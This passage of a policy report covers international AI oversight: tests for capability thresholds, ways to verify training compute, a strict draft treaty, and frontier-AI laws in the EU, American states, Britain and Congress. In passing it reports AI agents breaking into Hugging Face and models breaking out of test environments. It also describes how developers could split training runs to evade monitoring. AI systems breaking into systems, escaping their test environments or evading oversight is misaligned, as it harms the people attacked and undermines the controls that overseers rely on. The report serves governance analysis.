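A test-based threshold needs a precisely defined ability, a way to measure it and a rule for unclear results. Suppose the ability is helping untrained people with the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. Testers ask 100 volunteers to do a harmless version of the tasks with the model's help, and another 100 to do the same tasks without it. Twenty succeed with the model and ten without. The model seems to have doubled the success rate, but with groups this small the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 20 percentage points. The oversight body would have to decide in advance whether such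 a result counts as crossing the threshold.

The oversight body would also have to set the test conditions, such as the number of attempts and whether the safeguards are on. Testers need questions that the developer has not used in training, and they need to repeat the tests when the developer updates the model or gives it new tools. Barnett warns that existing benchmarks often miss important abilities, and that it is hard to turn a score into a level of risk.

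Another problem with tests is that copies of a model already exist by the time it can be tested, and Barnett notes that nobody has a reliable way to prove to another state that a developer has deleted them all. An oversight body should probably use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what happens to them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, similarly concludes that tests will eventually have to supplement limits on training compute.

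Governments would still argue about what the results mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is a useful precedent because it assesses the science separately from the talks on who should cut emissions. An AI body could likewise let scientists decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and let governments decide how to respond. But it would have to work faster than the climate panel, whose full assessments take several years. Even a yearly report, like that of the UN's new AI panel, would be too slow.

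### Calling states together

States can meet about a threshold only if someone tells them that a developer has crossed it or is about to. War on the Rocks, a security affairs publication, examines a demanding version of this reporting duty, in which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute and could carry it out only under monitoring.

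If both governments had to declare their training runs, each would give up some secrecy in return for warning of the other's plans. That is a good exchange if both mainly want to avoid surprises. But a government that expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly has a strong reason to hide a run, since declaring it would prompt its rival to speed up. The requirement is therefore most likely to fail for the most important models.

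Governments also need to settle the agenda before a meeting. They could agree, for example, to delay the release of any model that is unusually good at hacking while software companies use it to find and fix flaws in their own products. Without a plan like this, they might spend the first weeks arguing about whether the test was fair.

### What verification has to establish

Suppose states agree that every frontier model must pass a biological weapons test before release. Under the framework of Baker and colleagues, inspectors would need to establish four things:

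- The company tested the same model that it trained and now runs.
- The test gave the result that the company reported.
- The known data centres did no undeclared training.
- Nobody has a hidden data centre.

No single method does all of this well. The table compares four, with readiness mostly as Ansari rates it.

| Method | What it can detect | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
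| Chip registry | Missing or diverted chips, but not what they are doing | How much computing power a country has and where, including at military sites | Near term |
| Data-centre monitoring | Large sites, heavy use and, less reliably, AI training | Little beyond scale from outside; possibly models and data if inspectors record network traffic | Ready for rough detection; unproven against deliberate evasion |
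| On-site inspectors | Chips that do not match the registry, suspicious records, signs of tampering | Designs, security arrangements and military work | Ready for basic inspections |
| Checks built into chips | The number of operations and perhaps the type of work | Little if they work; potentially a great deal if they contain a flaw | Needs research |

### Counting chips

A registry would give every advanced AI chip an identity and track it from manufacture to destruction. This is practical because few factories can make such chips, and the most advanced of those factories depend on ASML's machines. Accounting for chips already in use would be harder. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for 45 clusters of 10,000.

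Regulators could check a chip's location by sending the chip a coded message from a server and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without copying the chip's secret key. Ansari reports an estimate that a few dozen servers to send the messages would cost less than $1 million over several years.

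In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the chip-tracking rules in the Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because Foster co-sponsors the bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia.

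### Watching data centres

Satellites can detect heat, and electricity meters show how heavily a site is being used. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. They therefore recommend tracking the chips themselves instead of relying on finding secret sites.

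Inspectors also need to know what a data centre is doing. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy, in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. If violations are rare, most of its alarms could still be false. Suppose 10 of 1,000 computing jobs are forbidden training, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind of job. It would flag nine or ten forbidden jobs and about 50 permitted ones, so about five in six alarms would be false.

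Developers could also split training between sites. Ansari cites an analysis showing that a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations could in theory look like 58 separate runs of 10²². Companies have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small compared with frontier models, and it is unclear whether the method can scale up as fast as frontier training does.

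### Sending inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the obvious precedent for inspections. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. In the 1980s, its inspectors visited declared sites in Iraq while the government ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere. After the programme was discovered, the agency obtained wider inspection powers, but only in countries that agree to them. An AI inspectorate would have the same problem with undeclared chips, which, unlike nuclear material, give off no radiation for border guards to detect.

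It also matters that inspections come as a surprise. The Chip Security Act allows "periodic" audits as one way to check chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, sensibly objects that a smuggler who knows the date of an audit can move the evidence.

Baker and colleagues recommend staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers, neither of which needs new technology. Inspectors can learn a lot this way because a large secret project needs many skilled staff, any of whom might talk. But these methods are hard to rely on in a country where employees risk prison for talking to foreigners.

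Secrecy is the main obstacle to thorough inspections. A Chinese inspector in an American laboratory might see how to build a better model, and neither country wants the other inside its military data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes installing special-purpose checking hardware in data centres and building a separate centre that both sides trust. A developer would declare its work, and the trusted centre would repeat randomly chosen pieces without showing them to the inspectors. If 1% of the pieces were false, a check of 300 would miss them all about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). These checks would not detect work done on chips outside those data centres. The same limit applies to the method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which would record the data moving in and out of a cluster.

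### Building the checks into chips

A chip could count its own operations, or produce a signed record of the program it ran. The H100 can already do some of this for cloud customers, but its protected mode does not cover work spread across many chips, such as frontier training. Ansari cites an estimate that suitable mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. By then a developer might need far less compute to train a dangerous model.

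These checks do not have to be unbreakable. A government laboratory could open a chip and alter it, but doing this to thousands would be very expensive and would leave traces that inspectors could find. A back door added during design or manufacture is more worrying, because it could affect every chip. China and the United States would each have to trust the security features in the other's chips, including Huawei's.

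Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are generally the least mature, with inspections the main exception. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and colleagues are similarly cautious, and want officials and companies to help test which arrangements both countries could accept.

### What open-weight models change

All four methods work best on training, which needs thousands of chips in one place or closely linked. Running a finished model takes far fewer. Barnett estimates that the leading open-weight models are about 1 terabyte in size. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so a group could run such a model on about $500,000 of hardware, which inspectors would be unlikely to find.

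An oversight body would therefore have to act before a developer publishes the weights. If open-weight models stay about three months behind the best closed ones, states that meet when a closed model first crosses a threshold have roughly three months before anyone can download a similar model. They could use that time to strengthen defences or to persuade the next developer not to publish. Persuading developers would be very hard without China, whose companies release the best open-weight models.

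### A strict draft treaty

Campaigners for a moratorium had drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) by the time of the Bletchley summit. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a more detailed treaty based on the same idea. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction. Their treaty would stop progress towards it, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing models.

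- **Training:** a ban above 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.
- **Chips:** within 120 days, states would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities, then update the register at least every 90 days.
- **Research:** limits on work that would make general-purpose models more capable or training easier to hide.
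- **Control:** a council that starts with only the United States and China, each with a veto, above a technical body that runs the inspections.
- **Enforcement:** sanctions and export controls at first, and in extreme cases action to disrupt a forbidden project.

The example model would exceed the training limit 24 times over. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, would also have broken it.

The research limits are the most controversial part, but without them, algorithmic progress would make a long halt harder to enforce. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored shrinks from 16 chips to about five after one year, and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual computers. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to make a long halt work.

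They admit that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building. The Call for Control asks for much less. A body that only checked whether companies had tested their models would not need to register every small computing cluster, though it could easily miss a secret project.

### Objections to a powerful body

Any institution that can locate the world's AI chips, and perhaps switch them off, could abuse that power. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of it. That may be a reason to accept some risk, but it doesn't restrain the new body. Baker and colleagues offer a better answer by proposing to monitor only uses that involve thousands of chips and to require several parties to approve any enforcement.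 The body could also do without an off-switch, as the IAEA does. Ansari expects many states to reject an off-switch controlled by a few chip-producing countries.

A treaty could also fall behind the technology. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. Either country could therefore restore an outdated limit by not approving the change. Negotiators could reverse this default by having the compute limit fall every year unless the council voted to keep it.

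The hardest objection concerns countries that refuse to join. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. Under the draft AI treaty, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-members. This could work while so few companies make these products, but it gives non-members another reason to smuggle chips or build their own industry. Barnett therefore wants governments to track chips and keep production concentrated now, even if they never decide to restrain AI.

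How much non-members matter depends on the body's aims. If it sets common tests, it provides most of its benefit even if a few countries stay out, and their developers may still want certificates to sell abroad. If it tries to cap what AI can do, one capable developer outside the agreement could make the cap ineffective.

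## How declarations become law, or take its place

By December 2026 the European Union and California had made safety frameworks and incident reporting compulsory for the largest developers, and similar laws in New York and Illinois were due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Three proposals before the US Congress would go further by letting the federal government block a dangerous model. Together, these laws and proposals cover much of what the declarations' signatories have asked for. But the EU settled its rules before most of the declarations existed, and the sponsors of the American bills mostly cite dangerous models and recent incidents. The clearest link between the declarations and the law is the companies' practice of publishing safety frameworks, which California made compulsory. In Britain, the search for an international agreement has become a reason to postpone a law.

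### The demands that are now binding

| Law | Who it covers | When it applies | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable general-purpose models | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market | Since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026; models on sale before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
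| California, SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same as California | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same as California | From 1 January 2027; yearly outside audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
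| Council of Europe AI convention | States that ratify it | Not yet in force | None for companies |

Most of the demands that recur in the declarations now appear in these laws, though often in a weaker form.

| Demand | EU AI Act and its code of practice | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Signatories of the code send one to the regulator and publish a summary where needed | Large developers must publish one and follow it |
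| Pre-deployment testing | Developers must evaluate the model, including by attacking it | Developers must do what their own framework provides, and summarize the results at release |
| Independent evaluation | The code requires it, with exceptions | Developers disclose how far they used outsiders; Illinois adds a yearly audit |
| Incident reporting | "Without undue delay"; the code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois |
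| Whistleblower protection | The EU's general whistleblower rules, since August 2026 | California bans retaliation; Illinois strengthens internal reporting |

The EU's penalties are much larger than California's. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could owe the EU up to $600 million, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California. For a company of that size, the Californian fine matters mainly because of the publicity.

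### The EU's duties and its code of practice

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly its term for frontier models. They must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it, whereas no declaration has given anyone comparable powers.

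The Act states these duties in a few lines, so it also provides for a code of practice that explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties and show the Commission how it does so by other means.

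The code demands more than most declarations. Before putting a model on sale, a signatory must give the AI Office a report on its risks. Outside evaluators must test the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. Signatories also agree to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable, which is very close to the promise to halt in the Seoul commitments. Both share the weakness that each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, but in the EU a regulator can challenge those criteria.

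By December 2026 the Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months, so there is little evidence yet of how strictly it will use this power. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

The EU's negotiators began discussing the main duties for these models well before the Bletchley summit and agreed on them in December 2023, a month after Bletchley and five months before Seoul. The declarations therefore cannot explain why the EU legislated. They may have influenced the code, since the Act requires the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it supports such codes.

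### California's law and the two that followed

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and its handling of risks from models used internally. When the company releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It may remove trade secrets and security details, but *SB 53*, unlike the Paris Call, requires it to describe the kind of information it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years.

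SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of their own models, which the Call for Control does not cover. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential. Starting in 2027, the public will get a yearly overview of incidents, without company names.

California's law defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Deception counts if a model uses it to get around its developer's controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face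 by OpenAI's agents was one of the most important AI incidents so far, but it injured no one and did nowhere near $1 billion in damage. The law would probably not have required OpenAI to report it unless the agents had also deceived the company in the way the law describes.

The whistleblower rules are more useful. They bar a developer from punishing an employee for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and an employee who sues and wins can recover legal costs. This gives an engineer in San Francisco protection that no foreign government in the Paris Call can provide. But the rules cover only staff who assess, manage or deal with the risk of critical incidents, and they do not protect an engineer who reports the danger to the British government.

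New York first passed a stricter law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature agreed to rewrite it on the model of California's law, and Hochul signed the final version in March 2026. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* reports that the maximum penalties fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and that enforcement moved to January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York's law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further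 rules, so the requirements may become stricter without a new law.

Illinois added the independent audits that California and New York had left out. Under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). The auditor must have proper expertise and no financial conflict of interest (Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026)). These rules answer part of the criticism of the White House Accord, under which a company could hire a lenient auditor. But the audit checks compliance, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak framework. The framework requirement also starts only in 2028 (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier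 AI Systems*), a year after most of the law takes effect.

In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce these laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so people harmed by a model cannot use them to sue its developer. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on how many experts the attorneys general can afford.

### The treaty that is waiting for ratification

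A binding international treaty on AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, which signed under President Biden. Only the EU had ratified it.

The convention takes effect at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more signatories had ratified in December 2026, the convention could not have taken effect before 1 April 2027.

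Britain, Canada, Japan and Norway signed both this convention and the Paris Call. They promised in Paris to act on frontier AI, but none had ratified the convention, which would give them legal duties. Ratification takes time, so the delay doesn't prove bad faith.

Ratification would add little to the oversight of frontier models anyway. The convention requires states to adopt measures to assess and reduce AI's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to require testing before first use "where appropriate". It leaves out national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. They can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to companies directly, Ukraine said it would take "other appropriate measures", and the EU, the only party to have ratified, said it would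 rely on its existing AI Act. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, the convention is hard on obligation but soft on precision and delegation, since a conference of the member states oversees it and no court can enforce it.

### How a voluntary practice became a duty

The best evidence that voluntary promises can lead to law, and not just precede it, is in SB 53 itself. In the opening findings, the legislators state that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as an industry best practice. The legislators used this practice as the model for the law. They concluded that reporting had to be mandatory because not every company's reporting was consistent and sufficient.

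California's SB 53 is weaker evidence for the influence of the Seoul commitments, which the law's findings do not mention. Anthropic had published its safety framework eight months before the Seoul summit. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed compulsory safety protocols in an earlier bill in February 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. So California might well have passed SB 53 without the summit. Seoul probably helped by increasing the number of companies with a framework, because legislators face less resistance when they require what most large developers already do.

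The legislators copied the procedure but left out the promise to stop. SB 53 requires a Californian developer to have thresholds and review its safeguards before release, but does not forbid it to release a model it considers too dangerous. If the developer's framework contains a promise to halt, the state can fine it for breaking that promise, as the California Legislature's analysis of the bill confirms. Companies can avoid this risk by making such promises outside the framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it removed its general promise to pause from the voluntary policy.

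A developer may change or remove promises even in the legal document, its framework, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Seoul commitments also let companies change their approaches if they explain why, but the law adds a deadline and a penalty.

### A common definition of AI, but not of the frontier

International texts have had a more traceable effect on definitions. In November 2023 the OECD revised the definition of an AI system that accompanies its AI principles. Under the revised definition, an AI system works out from its input, "for explicit or implicit objectives", how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The AI Act, the Council of Europe convention and SB 53 all use almost the same words. The convention's official commentary says that the drafters took the definition from the OECD. The shared phrasing makes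 it nearly certain that California's legislators borrowed it too, although they may have taken it from another law.

This helps companies, which would otherwise have to ask in each jurisdiction whether their product counts as AI. Frontier models clearly do, but it is harder to decide which models are capable enough to need special rules. The declarations offer little help with this because they define the frontier loosely or not at all, so legislators have set their own thresholds for training compute. A training run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, for example, is more than twice the EU's threshold but about a quarter of California's.

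Three American states reached a common definition by copying a statute, without any declaration. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their laws as using the same core template, including definitions and thresholds.

### The White House Accord as a yardstick

Regulators and courts can also use a non-binding text to judge what a careful company should do. No court appears to have used a frontier AI declaration this way. The nearest case involves the White House Accord, in which six companies promised to have outside auditors but set no date. Five days after the accord, President Trump set up a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", which in early December 2026 gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

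The same administration asked for the same thing two months later, so the accord is probably the source of the request. But officials worried by the summer's break-ins might have asked for auditors even without the accord. The deadline is addressed to frontier developers in general. If that means all of them, it extends the promise to companies that never made it, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

No federal statute requires such an auditor, so it is doubtful that the task force can punish a company that misses the deadline. The government can apply pressure in other ways, such as through its purchases of AI. The promise, though voluntary, now has a date, and officials can ask each company in January to name its auditor.

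SB 53 could give the declarations a similar role in law. A developer must describe how it approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. The tests that Britain's AI Security Institute is preparing for the G20 might count as such standards. However, a developer only has to describe its approach, so it could probably comply by explaining why it follows some standards and not others.

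### Britain's delayed bill

Britain is the clearest example of an international text competing with domestic law. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and its new government repeated the aim that July. By December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. A parliamentary committee called for one in September, but the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come first.

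Burnham's stated order of priorities is direct evidence that the search for an agreement is now holding up the bill. But the bill was already late when he proposed the Manchester Compact in November 2026, so the search cannot have caused the original delay. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were holding the bill back to stay in line with the Trump administration.

Britain has a sensible reason to wait for the G20 to accept rules before it legislates, because acting alone carries more risk. Most leading developers are American, and if British law differed from everyone else's, they might release models late in Britain or cooperate less with the AI Security Institute, whose access depends on their agreement. But the EU, California, New York and Illinois all legislated without waiting for one another, and the companies kept selling there. If Britain waits for the Manchester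 summit in November 2027, it can hardly have a law before 2028, four years after promising one. It could reduce the drawbacks of waiting by passing a short law now on incident reporting, which it wants other countries to accept anyway.

Declarations do not always slow legislation. Some critics expected the White House Accord to reduce the pressure on Congress, but members put forward two stronger proposals within ten weeks. Representative Sara Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Britain's delay may therefore have more to do with what its government wants than with any general effect of declarations.

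### Three proposals in the US Congress

Federal law does not yet require any frontier developer to test a model before release. Executive Order 14409 provides for a voluntary review, but in August 2026 senators told the administration that a rigorous process "requires a statutory framework" (Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026)). Three proposals would create such a framework. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim and colleagues explain, but they differ on who would check the models.

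| Proposal | Who checks models | How the government could stop one | Demand it would make binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Licensed private organisations | An emergency order | Safety frameworks, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent private organisations | By refusing approval, which every advanced model would need before release | Mandatory checks before deployment |
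| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer; discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | By blocking release, or by an emergency order | Safety frameworks, incident reporting and testing before both internal and external deployment |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the July version, as described in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the largest developers would have to hire a licensed organisation with access to unredacted records at any time. If that organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The company could demand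 a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Anthropic's draft bill would have required the government to convince a court first, which is one reason Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker.

The July version also includes a general test of how much risk is acceptable, which every declaration since Seoul has avoided. A developer's safeguards would be good enough if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This test is permissive. Suppose a company expects a model to bring $50 billion in benefits, with a 1% chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes, although few regulators would let a chemical plant open on those terms. The company would also benefit from optimistic forecasts, which its outside evaluators would have to challenge.

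The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December (Targeted News Service), comes closest to the "mandatory pre-deployment testing" in the Call for Control, but Schiff's idea has a different source. A week before the Call's launch, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) described independent monitors inside AI companies as one of the most promising suggestions in the debate and called for a law requiring them at every company. Amodei had just offered evaluators that kind of access at Anthropic. Here again, a legislator wanted to make a voluntary offer a legal requirement because some companies would not otherwise make it.

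Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would hold developers liable when their models do unintended things to third parties, which goes well beyond the Paris Call's vague wording on responsibility. It is also the first to deal directly with the pace of development. Officials could require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let them ban fully automated AI research. This would provide a legal means of slowing down, which the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for, but only for companies within reach of American law. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, and most of the other provisions after 18 months.

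The sponsors' explanations suggest that the declarations had little to do with these proposals. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model led her to support the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, according to LawAI. Jacobs cited models that "break out of test environments", and Beyer cited recent incidents and warnings from experts. Their statement came out ten days after the Paris Call and does not mention it. The same incidents probably prompted both the declarations and the bills, so the two would have appeared around the same time even if neither influenced the other.

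None of the proposals has become law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and its summary named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the target. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two proposals. The Senate had already shown its reluctance to override the states in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If that approach holds, a federal law would add to state rules instead of weakening them.

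### How far these laws reach

A government can regulate what foreign companies sell on its territory, including AI models. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, and a developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The state laws are similarly broad on paper. Crowell & Moring conclude that they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which means practically every major developer in the world. These laws can therefore affect companies whose own governments refused to sign a declaration.

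The thresholds limit this reach. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a thirtieth of the states' threshold and a third of the EU's. Later models are larger, but developers that need less computing power for the same ability can stay below the thresholds for longer. A well-funded laboratory with no product would also escape most of the state duties, because those duties depend on revenue. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the Legislature would have to make any change.

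Fines also work only against companies that do business in the regulator's jurisdiction. OpenAI and Google have offices and paying customers in Europe, but a developer that only publishes open weights may have neither, and people who have downloaded the weights will keep their copies whatever a regulator orders. A company can also withhold models from a market, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its Llama models in the EU.

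Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest to regulate. The AI Act's duties apply only to models put on the market, and its preamble exempts a company's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Suppose a company in Shenzhen trains a powerful model and uses it only for AI research. If the model broke into a Lyon hospital's computer systems, French prosecutors could investigate with China's help, but no European regulator would have had the right to see any tests of the model beforehand. California's SB 53 does not mention location in its definition of a developer, so its rules on internal use might apply to the company on paper. California would still have to convince an American court that it had authority over the company, and then find a way to collect any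 fine.

California has much more power over OpenAI and Anthropic, which are based in San Francisco. The SAFE AI Act would go further and let federal evaluators test American companies' models before internal use. Only the Chinese government could impose a comparable rule on models that stay inside Chinese companies.
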